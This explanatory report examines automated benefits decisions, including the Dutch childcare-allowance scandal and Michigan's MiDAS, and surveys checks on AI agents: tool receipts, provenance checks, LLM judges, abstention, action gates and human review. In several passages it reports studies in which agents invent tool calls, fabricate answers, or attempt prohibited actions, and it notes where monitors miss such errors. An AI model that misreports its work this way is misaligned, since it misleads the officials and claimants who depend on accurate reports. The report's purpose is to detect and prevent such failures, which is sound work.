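The slowest part is compensation for larger losses, such as a job, a house or a parent's health. More than 20,000 parents had claimed it by June 2026. The ministry is moving parents to routes that mostly use standard amounts, because it estimated that the original committee would need another ten to twenty years to work through its queue. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the main route, run by a foundation, closes about 300 claims a month and needs to close at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. At the current rate, the 7,250 claims the foundation held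 in July would take about two years to close.

Parents whose losses exceed the standard amounts can ask for an individual calculation, but they have to show that the scandal caused the loss and how large it was. A father who has already been harmed once because he could not find a receipt may now need accounts he threw away years ago to prove the loss of his business in 2014.

Requiring less proof can also lead to compensating people who were not victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that this had happened with at least 20,000 of the compensated parents. Many had qualified on the grounds that the tax office stopped their allowance without writing to them first, but its records showed that it had sent letters. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), NRC relied on seven closely involved sources and on internal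 emails and memos, and government auditors had confirmed that the letter records were accurate.

Sandra Palmen, the minister responsible, called the report incorrect and incomplete. She said that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how parents responded, and that a parent could be a victim for several reasons at once. She is right that a letter in the records does not settle a case, as Lund's old address shows. But she has ruled out reassessing the parents, so the ministry cannot show that NRC's figure is wrong. She said reassessment would be impractical and would alarm families who were promised that their compensation was final.

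If NRC is right, the government paid at least €600 million to people it did not owe, about 5% of the expected cost of the operation. It had chosen to believe parents when it could not check their accounts quickly. Stricter checks would have reduced overpayment but made real victims wait even longer.

### Effects on health, housing and families

The effects of losing money are harder to measure than the amount lost, because families who lose a benefit often had other problems already. Someone whose benefit stops may be depressed a year later because of the decision, or because of the illness that led to the claim. A useful study needs to compare people who lost their money or their home with similar people who kept theirs.

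The best evidence on housing comes from American eviction courts. *Eviction and Poverty in American Cities* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) compares tenants in Chicago and New York, where courts assign cases to judges at random and some judges evict more readily than others. Tenants who drew a strict judge were otherwise similar to those who drew a lenient one, so the study could attribute differences between the groups to eviction. Over the next two years, an eviction order increased homelessness and hospital visits and reduced earnings and access to credit. The study did not look at wrongly stopped benefits, but it shows why even a 2% chance of eviction belongs in H, and why the harm from eviction is much greater than the loss of a month's rent.

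In the Dutch scandal, the tax office wrongly called Renate Wolbers and Jeroen Wolterink fraudsters and demanded tens of thousands of euros from them. Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) reports that an independent examination of the couple and their children concluded that the scandal had caused the family's psychiatric complaints. Their lawyer says it is the first time anyone has established such a link in a civil case. An examination of one family can't show how common such illness is among the other 43,000 parents.

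More than 1,100 children of victims went into care, according to DutchNews (2026), but that figure does not show how many placements the scandal caused. In 2022 Statistics Netherlands compared victims' families with similar families and did not find that becoming a victim had raised the chance of a child protection order. An average can still hide cases in which debt was the deciding factor, and finding them would require rereading the files. The government had promised to reassess the placements but was not doing so as of September 2026, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). The broadcaster interviewed one family whose two daughters, aged 12 and 13, had recently come home from foster care.

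The people most likely to be wrongly flagged are often the least able to cope with it. People wrongly flagged by averaging tend to have little saved. Dutch officials gave extra attention to people with dual nationality. The Netherlands' human rights institute upheld 28 of the 31 discrimination complaints it ruled on, though people with strong complaints are the most likely to file one. A family that depends on several benefits can lose all of them to deductions for a false debt, while a better-off family might pay the same debt from savings and dispute it later. In the formula, such groups have a lower p and a higher H, so a single threshold based on averages will allow an agency to act first against the people it harms most.

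### The cost of unchecked fraud and slow payments

Michigan's later history supports the case for automatic checks. In April 2020 the state's unemployment rate reached 22.7%, and 3.5 million people claimed benefits during the pandemic. If staff had spent one hour on each claim, the work would have taken nearly 2,000 people a full year. An eligible claimant can lose her home if her first payment takes six months, just as she can if her payments stop by mistake, but nobody counts the delay as a false positive.

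The state did pay quickly, but auditors found at least $3.9 billion in improper payments, about a tenth of the total, and most of it was probably gone for good, according to Bridge Michigan. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) reports that by December 2023 the agency had recovered more than $90 million and its crackdown had led to charges against 162 people and 90 convictions. The recovered money is about 2% of the improper payments. Not all of those payments were fraud, but such a low recovery rate means that B can be large for a new claim. A criminal using a stolen identity may collect thousands of dollars and disappear, so it can be worth holding the first payment for a few days while someone verifies the claimant.

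That argument does not apply to the rest of what MiDAS did. A claimant with a known employer and address is unlikely to disappear before she can answer a question, and declaring her a fraudster immediately recovers no more than doing so later would. Software that treats claimants harshly may also punish real fraud too lightly. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a later audit found that the agency had set penalties too low 49.4% of the time, partly because MiDAS was programmed incorrectly, and may have missed $840 million as a result.

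Fraud screening during a surge in claims can also go wrong. EPIC cites an audit which found that another fraud-detection system was only 46% accurate and had wrongly flagged 600,000 eligible claimants. If 46% accurate means that 46% of its flags were right, the system flagged about 1.1 million people, and stopping their payments first would have been justified only if H was less than 0.85 times B. For someone who had just lost a job and had no savings, a stopped payment could easily do more harm than that.

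## Automatic checks before a decision takes effect

The more wrong flags an agency removes before it acts, the easier it is to justify stopping a payment first. Writing to every claimant removes many wrong flags but takes weeks. Software can run other checks in seconds, after an agent reaches its conclusion about Teresa Lund and before the instruction to stop her payment gets to the payment system.

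Each of these checks compares two things and raises an alarm if they disagree, so it misses any error that leaves them in agreement, no matter how often it runs.

### Format, range and consistency checks

The simplest checks compare a value with a rule. A format check rejects a date of birth in a thirteenth month. It can also reject most national numbers in which someone has swapped two digits, if the numbers include a check digit calculated from the other digits, as many real ones do. A range check compares a value with plausible limits. It would flag the 17,400 returned when an agent requests a year of Lund's wages instead of a month. A consistency check compares fields with each other, such as a return date with a departure date.

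Programmers usually write these rules by hand, but software can also extract them from past cases. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) extracted about 15,000 rules from 400 error-free agent runs in under two seconds. Typical rules required a price to be positive, a status to be one of a few words, or a result to repeat the identifier in the query. When a tool's result broke a rule, the program attached a note that named the problem and listed other tools the agent could try.

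In tests with deliberately corrupted results, four models completed 90 of 320 tasks with the notes and 35 without them. Notes that left out the list of tools did not help. A warning that Lund's travel record looks odd may therefore do little unless it also includes other places for the agent to check.

The notes added 7% to the cost of a run and raised completion by 15 percentage points. A second model that reviewed each call before it ran added 498% to the cost and raised completion by about 4 points. On tasks with no planted error, the notes turned five failed runs into successes and five successful runs into failures.

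When the researchers planted faults modelled on real incidents, the rules caught 25 of the 30 that affected numbers or categories but only 6 of the 27 inside plausible text. Range checks also can't flag a wrong number that is plausible, such as monthly earnings of 2,350, because many people earn that much.

### Confirming that a query ran

An agent can report a search it never made. The harness that runs the model's tool calls can expose this by keeping its own record. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the harness issues a receipt for every call, listing the tool, the number of results and the main facts returned. The harness signs each receipt with a secret key that the model never receives, so the model can't forge one. A program then compares the agent's claims with the receipts.

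Basu tested this on 1,800 scenarios, 1,200 of them with a planted error. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It raised false alarms on 4% of correct answers and took about 12 milliseconds. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers caught only 45% of errors and raised false alarms on 12% of correct answers. Real errors may be subtler than planted ones, so an agency should expect lower detection rates.

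Answers that passed every receipt check were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the errors came from tools that had returned wrong data. That rate depends on data quality, so if 4% of an agency's records are wrong, statements that each rest on one record can be correct only about 96% of the time, even if every receipt is valid.

A program can also replay a query and compare the results. Gurram replayed 10,396 logged results from simulated tools and reproduced all of them, apart from the run dates in weather forecasts. With a real database, a replay may differ because the data has changed, for example if the ferry company sent its passenger list overnight. The agency can store the original result with its date to tell such an update from an error. A changed result is a good reason to hold the stop instruction.

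Receipts and replays confirm what a query returned, but not that it was the right query. A program can check that by comparing the call's arguments with the case file. If the national number in the call differs from the one on Lund's file, the program blocks the result. Gurram suggests this comparison to catch the wrong arguments that spoiled so many runs, but has not yet tested it fairly. The comparison would not help when the agent searches by name and date of birth, because both women named Teresa Lund share them.

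### Tracing each statement to the file

Provenance for a summary means a link from each statement to the passage that supports it. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) does this for hospital records. It splits a summary into single statements, retrieves up to 50 related facts from the patient's record for each one, and uses a language model to classify the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record.

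The researchers compared the system's verdicts with the consensus of doctors, who spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements. On sentences from model-written summaries, the best version agreed with the consensus 92.7% of the time, while individual doctors agreed with each other 84.7% of the time. The record supported most of those sentences, so a system that approved everything would also have scored well. On summaries written by doctors, which included facts they had learned outside the available notes, agreement was only about 79%, even after the researchers made agreement easier by merging the two negative verdicts. A benefits agency would have the same problem with anything a caseworker heard by phone and did not write down.

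This check would catch the invented move to Lund's sister, because the file contains no record of it. But it would approve a sentence that accurately repeats an outdated note. Chung and colleagues point out that their system treats the record as true and can't detect omissions.

Detecting omissions requires a list of what the summary should contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, doctors wrote down the key facts of each case, and several language models then voted on whether a summary included them. An agency could require every summary of a residence case to state the claimant's employer, latest wage and last recorded journey. That would work for routine cases, but someone would still have to read the file to find an unusual fact such as the funeral.

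### A second model as judge

Many developers have another language model review the agent's work. Researchers often measure how well such a judge agrees with people using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the judge and the person agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each calls 70% of answers wrong, they would agree by chance on 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²). Agreement on 79% then gives a kappa of 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

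Gurram compared 17 combinations of judge and prompt with human labels on 100 agent runs. Agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, and changing the prompt could shift a single judge's kappa by as much as 0.39. An agency that validates a judge therefore has to test it again whenever someone edits the prompt.

The judges did worse at detecting the damage from a wrong argument. One wrong argument raised the error rate by 22 points when Gurram scored the answers with a deterministic program, or by almost 45 where the calls had run cleanly. The rises were only 2.5 and 9.6 points when a panel of three models did the scoring. The panel was given only a description of each task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", not the temperature the tool should have returned. It marked about two-thirds of the answers as wrong whether or not Gurram had altered the call.

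People did not do much better with the same limited information. The program and the human majority disagreed on 18 of 85 runs. The underlying data supported the program in 16 of those runs and the people in none. In eight of the disagreements, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

In another test, GPT-5, one of the leading models of 2025, judged whether an agent's run had ended in a false answer. It was right in 70.6% of the runs that Liu and colleagues collected, while always answering "false" would have been right in 64%. However, the test had probably left out the easiest runs.

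Judges are more reliable when the question is narrow. The panel in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* only had to decide whether a particular fact was in a summary, and it agreed with the majority vote of seven doctors more closely (kappa 0.81) than a single expert did (0.67).

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) first built a monitor that used a model to decide whether an agent's final answer was invented. It rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. They then replaced most of the model's judgement with code that looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and recalculates totals. A model now checks only whether the agent answered the question it was given. Another part of the monitor follows the run after an error and advises the agent.

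Across 2,100 runs with faulty tools, the new monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut false answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. In most of the remaining runs, the agent acknowledged that it had failed. The monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, which is substantial for an agent that took about 11 steps. For one of the four agents, Claude Haiku 4.5, correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points and false answers by 6.9.

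The monitor helped least when a tool returned only part of the data, reducing false answers from 38.3% to 32.1%. In one run, an agent received only half the rows, added them correctly, and reported total revenue of 32,000. The true total was 48,750. An agent could make the same mistake if the travel database sent only the first page of Lund's journeys, ending with a departure. The database's developers could prevent this by including the total number of records in every reply, so that a program could detect missing ones.

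### Why two checks can miss the same error

If one check misses 10% of errors and another also misses 10%, together they miss 1% only if their misses are unrelated. More generally, if each misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m at 10%, a correlation of 0.4 gives 4.6%, more than four times the 1% that an agency might expect.

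Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

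9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would have done this less than once. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so an agency that treated a unanimous panel as near-certain would be wrong about one time in eleven on questions like these. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

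Buying models from different companies helps less than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and a cheaper type of automatic judge.

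Those correlations come from models that reason alike. In a benefits office, the models may also make the same error because they read the same false record. Suppose the matching software has attached the other Teresa Lund's journey to the claimant's file. The first model reads that she left in March and stayed away for five months, and concludes that she has exceeded the 60-day limit. The second model reads the same record and approves the conclusion. Neither has misread the record or miscounted the days, so a third model, or a much better one, would reach the same conclusion from it.

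### Checking another source

Independent verification means checking a fact against a source that does not share the first source's errors. Lund's wage record is an independent check on the travel record. Her employer reported her wages for a different purpose, and the tax database identifies her by national number, so the false match on her name and birthday can't affect both records.

Bayes' theorem shows how much such a source can add. Suppose 38% of travel flags are right, as in HMRC's first rollout. Suppose also that an employer reports wages for on-site work during the absence for 90% of the employed claimants who never left, and for 5% of those who did, because of late payments and payroll mistakes. If the wages are there, the chance that the flag is right falls to

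(0.38 × 0.05) / (0.38 × 0.05 + 0.62 × 0.90) ≈ 3%.

The employment check that HMRC dropped relied on this kind of evidence. The 5% and 90% figures are invented, and the calculation applies only to people with jobs.

If the second database had copied the travel record, its agreement would leave the chance that the flag was right at 38%. An agency therefore needs to know where each database gets its data before it counts two of them as separate evidence.

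Basu recommends cross-source checks for high-stakes claims and estimates that such checks, which need network requests, take 200 to 500 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters for a monthly payment. It is likely to be harder to get legal access to a second database and to deal with people who are missing from it.

### Declining to decide

If the sources conflict, the software can abstain and pass the case to an official. Two numbers describe a system that does this. Coverage is the share of cases it decides, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. With C correct decisions, E wrong ones and N cases in total, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives them as

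coverage = (C + E) / N and selective risk = E / (C + E).

The usual method, set out in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), is to give each case an uncertainty score and decide only the cases below a threshold. A stricter threshold can lower the risk of error, but it leaves more cases undecided. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener described this trade-off in 2010, according to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026).

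If a system abstains on any cases it would have gotten wrong, it makes fewer wrong decisions, so that drop alone can't show that a check works. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 cases.

| Method | Cases decided | Wrong decisions | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide every case | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| Abstain on 200 cases at random | 800 | 80 | 80% | 10% |
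| Abstain on 200 doubtful cases | 800 | 40 | 80% | 5% |

A vendor could describe the second row as a 20% cut in errors, although the software has not identified any doubtful cases. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that a fair test has to compare methods at the same coverage. At a minimum, a check has to beat random abstention.

Gurram applied this test to a runtime monitor that abstains after an agent's second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. The monitor makes no model calls and takes about 7 millionths of a second per run. With GPT-4o-mini, it cut the share of tasks answered wrongly from 55.8% to 32.8% while abstaining on a third of the tasks. Abstaining on as many tasks at random would have cut it to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing the right tasks. Of the tasks the agent still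 answered, it got 49% wrong.

The rule about tool errors accounted for most of the monitor's benefit. The rule about numbers performed worse than chance, partly because it mistook list numbering and parts of dates for unsupported figures. Under the more reliable deterministic scoring, the whole monitor did no better than chance. It abstained on 186 tasks, and the agent had got 100 of these wrong in a separate run without the monitor. Abstaining on the same number of tasks at random would have caught about 130 errors. Differences between the two runs explain part of the gap.

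Other signals have done better. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested models that checked their own answers to multiple-choice questions. It measured error rates at 80% coverage, which counts only the 80% of answers scored as most reliable. For one small model, Qwen-7B, the error rate on a science test was 27.1% with the self-check and 36.9% with a score based on the average probability of the answer's words. On a second test, the error rate was 39.5% with the self-check, 44.4% with the average-probability score, and 37.5% with a different probability score.

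An agent can also report its own failures. Sethi and colleagues made a model write a line with "OK" or "FAILED", which a harness can find with a simple text search. They rated the label as faithful in at least 99.7% of the answers that included it, so a harness could block the next action when it finds "FAILED".

How much an agency should abstain depends on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong decision is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the average value per case is proportional to

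coverage × (0.1 − risk).

Deciding 80% of cases with a risk of 5% then has the same value as deciding 50% with a risk of 2%. Deciding every case with a risk of 10% has no value. This calculation leaves out the cost of the cases that go to officials. Including it would favour the higher coverage.

### Limits on what an agent can do

The last check before an action can be a fixed rule, or gate, between the agent and the payment system. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested gates on a simulated airline whose software carried out any properly written instruction, even one that broke the airline's policy. For example, before the agent could cancel a booking, a gate looked up the booking and checked whether the fare and insurance allowed cancellation. If they didn't, the gate blocked the cancellation and gave the agent a reason.

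Four gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% without extra model calls, and a larger repeat gave almost the same improvement. Nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation gate, which was right all 161 times it blocked something. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. An agency that installed several gates and measured only the overall result could easily miss such an inaccurate gate. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, also tried prohibited actions, and the gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test.

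A gate for Lund's benefit could block any instruction to stop payment unless the case system shows that the agency wrote to her at least a month earlier and that a second source supports the reason. The agency would also have to decide what happens if the gate fails. Reddy and colleagues let the agent's action proceed in that case. For an instruction to stop payment, blocking it is safer, because Lund would then keep receiving her money if the software failed.

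Limits can also reduce the harm from errors that no check detects. The payment system could accept stop instructions only for a future date, so that an official has time to cancel them, and the agency could choose not to give the agent a tool for reporting debts to a credit bureau. The agency could also cap the number of stops each week. If complaints take six weeks to reveal a new fault, a cap of 50 stops a week limits the harm to 300 people. HMRC, which had no such cap, suspended almost 24,000 payments in three months. A cap would slow the recovery of money from people who had really emigrated, and it would not protect the first 300 people affected by a fault.

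### What still gets through in Lund's case

The table runs the errors from Lund's claim through these checks.

| Error | Check that could stop it |
|---|---|
| The agent reports her wages without running a query | Receipt for each tool call |
| The agent swaps two digits of her national number | Comparison of the call with her case |
| The agent compares a year's wages with a monthly limit | Range check |
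| The summary says she moved to live with her sister | Search for a supporting passage |
| The file contains another woman's journey | Comparison with her July wages |
| Her own return by ferry is missing | Comparison with wages after her trip |
| A former employer still reports 900 a month | None of these |

The checks against Lund's wages work only because she has a job she must do in person. If she had been on unpaid leave for all five months that the other woman was abroad, the tax database would have held nothing to contradict that journey. The software probably would not have abstained either, because the false match scored 29.64, well above the threshold of 25 for an automatic link.

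The former employer's report passes the automatic checks even while she is working. Her recorded earnings of 2,350 are in the normal range, and the query used her correct national number. The receipt is valid, a replay gives the same figure, and the summary repeats it accurately. A second model would add 1,450 and 900 and approve the result. Her travel record is irrelevant. Her bank statements would show that the shop has paid her nothing since January, but the agency doesn't have them, so it would have to ask her or the shop.

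## When human review catches errors and when it does not

An official who phoned the shop would learn that it has not paid Teresa Lund since January, which none of the automatic checks could establish. Many agencies rely on staff to catch errors like this, and some assure the public that a trained employee makes every decision. Human review protects Lund only if the employee can find the error and is free to act on it.

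### What a reviewer needs

In 2024 Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective human oversight of AI. The person overseeing the system needs enough power over the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and intentions that suit the job. In a benefits office, these conditions depend on practical matters such as what is on the official's screen and how many files are in the queue.

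The official needs to see the original records. A one-page summary may put Lund's earnings at 2,350 without mentioning that the figure combines earnings from two employers. HMRC staff had little evidence beyond the travel match when they suspended child benefit payments, and an officer's check of the AI text in Kémy Adé's refusal was of little use unless the officer also read her application.

Checking also takes time. An official who reviews 200 files in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If reading Lund's file and phoning the shop takes 20 minutes, that one case takes up the time available for about eight files.

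Experienced officials know where to look for errors. Someone who has seen a forgotten payroll entry before will be suspicious of a record that shows a care worker with two jobs, one of which always pays exactly 900. Tusikov and Haggart argue in Policy Options that staff who rely on AI lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes. They also describe Project UNIR, a 2025 overhaul of social assistance in Quebec that replaced each client's assigned official with several officials in different regions, each handling part of the file. One man killed himself after staff wrongly told him he was ineligible. Tusikov and Haggart think the mistake did more damage because nobody dealing with him knew his whole case.

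An official who finds an error needs the authority to block the decision. At the US Social Security Administration, Jeremiah Schofield's office refused to record living immigrants as dead, but someone in another office did it instead. In Lund's case, an objection would have to block the stop instruction until the agency had resolved the objection.

Even officials with the authority to overrule the software may have reasons not to. If the agency sets a daily quota and demands a written explanation only from those who overrule the software, agreeing is quicker and safer for the official. The agency could instead ask for a one-line reason either way and allow extra time for cases that need a phone call.

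### How many errors remain after review

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions, 3% of them rely on a wrong input, and every wrong input leads to a wrong decision. If reviewers catch 60% of those 3,000 errors, 1,200 wrong decisions remain.

Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. Let p be the share of decisions that are wrong, c the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and o the share of right decisions that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

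pc > (1 − p)o.

If 3% of 100,000 automated decisions are wrong and reviewers correct 60% of those errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers wrongly change fewer than about 1.9% of the correct decisions. If they wrongly change 1%, they correct 1,800 decisions and introduce 970 new errors, so the total falls from 3,000 to 2,170. If they wrongly change 2%, they introduce 1,940 errors and the total rises to 3,140. The new errors may be less serious than the old ones, because paying someone for a month too long usually does less harm than wrongly stopping a payment.

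Staff involvement can be a weak guarantee of accuracy. Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined fraud findings in which staff had played some part and had to reverse nearly half of them.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can plant errors and measure how many of them people catch. They usually do this to study automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. Approving the stop on Lund's benefit would be an error of commission, while continuing to pay a claimant who had emigrated, because the agent did not flag the case, would be an error of omission.

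In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
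|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If benefits officials caught errors at the rates in the last column, they would miss between about 1,600 and 2,400 of the agency's 3,000 wrong decisions. An average score could easily hide these misses. If 97% of the suggestions were right, the inexperienced radiologists would still rate about 78% of all mammograms correctly, even though they would misjudge four out of five of those with a wrong suggestion.

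*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that language models also give fluent reasons for their advice, which may make bad advice more convincing. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six invented cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The advice was free of errors for one group and contained serious errors in three of the six cases for the other. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

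Doctors offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average and the others 84.9%, according to a newsletter by Patel. The gap is 11.6 points, or 14 after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the unadjusted gap in those cases was about 23 points. Training and the freedom to ignore the AI were not enough to protect the doctors from the flawed advice. But both groups had the AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no AI advice.

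People can make fewer mistakes overall with AI advice while becoming worse at catching the AI's own mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved unaided. The factor of ten presumably refers to odds, in which case correct advice would raise someone's chance of being right from 50% to 91%. If wrong advice lowered the same person's chance to 30%, they would gain 41 points from right advice and lose 20 from wrong advice, and would do better on average with any AI that was right more than a third of the time.

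Human reviewers can also fail to use advice that is better than their own judgement. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of a group of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. Those doctors scored 76% and the rest 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. GPT-4 is now old, but the result suggests that a reviewer who often disagrees with the software is not necessarily a good one.

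Later studies found more benefit. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' decisions about patient care, and suggests that training increases the benefit. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors also did better with a model's help. But they diagnosed the same 40 cases twice on the same day, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing them a second time.

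Doctors in a real clinic may copy less than those in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes whether the chatbot had been involved, and did little better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but nobody planted errors, so the trial does not show how many the specialists would have caught.

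None of these experiments tested benefits officials, who may do worse. A doctor who reads an invented case usually has the facts needed to reject a wrong diagnosis, but an official who reads Lund's file would not learn from it that the shop stopped paying her.

### What helps reviewers catch more

Having people decide before they see the machine's advice reduces over-reliance. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways to get people to think first, such as making them wait for the advice. Participants using these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who received it with an explanation, but they disliked the designs that helped most. In Lund's case, the official would look at her wages and journeys and record a view before opening the agent's conclusion. This takes longer, and it doesn't help when the records are wrong and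 the official has no other source.

Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, but *Trusting the Tool* notes that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues demonstrated this with mazes in 2023. A hard maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly see whether a highlighted path runs into a wall. Similarly, a paragraph on why Lund has probably emigrated is hard to check, but if a link to the travel record appears next to her July payslip, the official can see within seconds that the two conflict.

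Another option is to warn the reviewer about doubtful advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. About half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light signal for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. These doctors scored significantly higher than those who saw only the advice.

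The planted errors were probably easier for the traffic light to flag than errors in an office would be, because the three rating models were not especially likely to share them. When models make the same mistake on their own, as they often do, the light may be green, which could make the official less careful than having no light at all.

Rare errors are hard for people to find even without automation. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If 3% of inputs are wrong, an official will see long runs of correct files and may stop expecting errors.

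To help keep screeners alert, airport security inserts images of fake weapons into the X-rays they examine. A benefits agency could similarly add files with known errors to its officials' queues, as long as its software removed them before any letter or payment went out. This would also let the agency estimate the share of errors that officials catch. If they catch 60 out of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, since officials who catch every impossible birth date may still miss a false match.

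Workload matters because checking depends on attention. In a 2010 review of research from aviation, medicine and the military, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained over-reliance on automation as a problem of how people divide their attention, and found it mainly when people were doing several tasks at once. More training or effort may not help an official who has to answer the phone while clearing 200 files. An agency can change the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, and automation bias seems to vary with all three, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

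### Arrests after a false face match

Police who use face recognition have the time and authority that many benefits officials lack, but some have still arrested people without checking the match. The software compares a photo, often from a security camera, with a database and lists the most similar faces. Britain's police database holds more than 16.5 million facial images, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. If one stranger in a million looked enough like the suspect to be listed, a search would return 16 or 17 innocent people even if the suspect was not in the database.

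The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of the people affected, knew of 15 wrongful arrests in the United States by June 2026, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). At least one more has come to light since, that of Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky, which was not among the ten states on the ACLU's list. The count is a minimum, because a case becomes public only if someone finds out that police used the software and reports it. Nobody knows how many searches led police to the right person, so the count can't be used to calculate an error rate.

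Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, was one of the 15. In August 2024 police arrested him on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. A sheriff's employee had run grainy images through the software, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked his photo from a lineup.

Police already had evidence against the match. One employee had called the suspect a regular customer, but Dillon lived five hours away and said he had never been to the town. A search of licence plate cameras had not found his car nearby. By the ACLU's account, the police left all of this out when they asked a judge for a warrant. The judge was also a human reviewer, but saw only what the police had chosen to include. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

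The lineup was not an independent second source. According to Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the witness had not seen the crime. A lineup is also weaker evidence after a face search, because the software selects people who look like the person in the searched image. As an invented example, suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent one, found by ordinary police work, 10% of the time. If half of the suspects are guilty, 86% of those picked will be guilty. If the innocent suspects are instead lookalikes whom witnesses pick 40% of the time, 60% of those picked will be guilty. For the same reason, an agency shouldn't treat a matching name and birthday as confirmation of a link that its software made by name and birthday.

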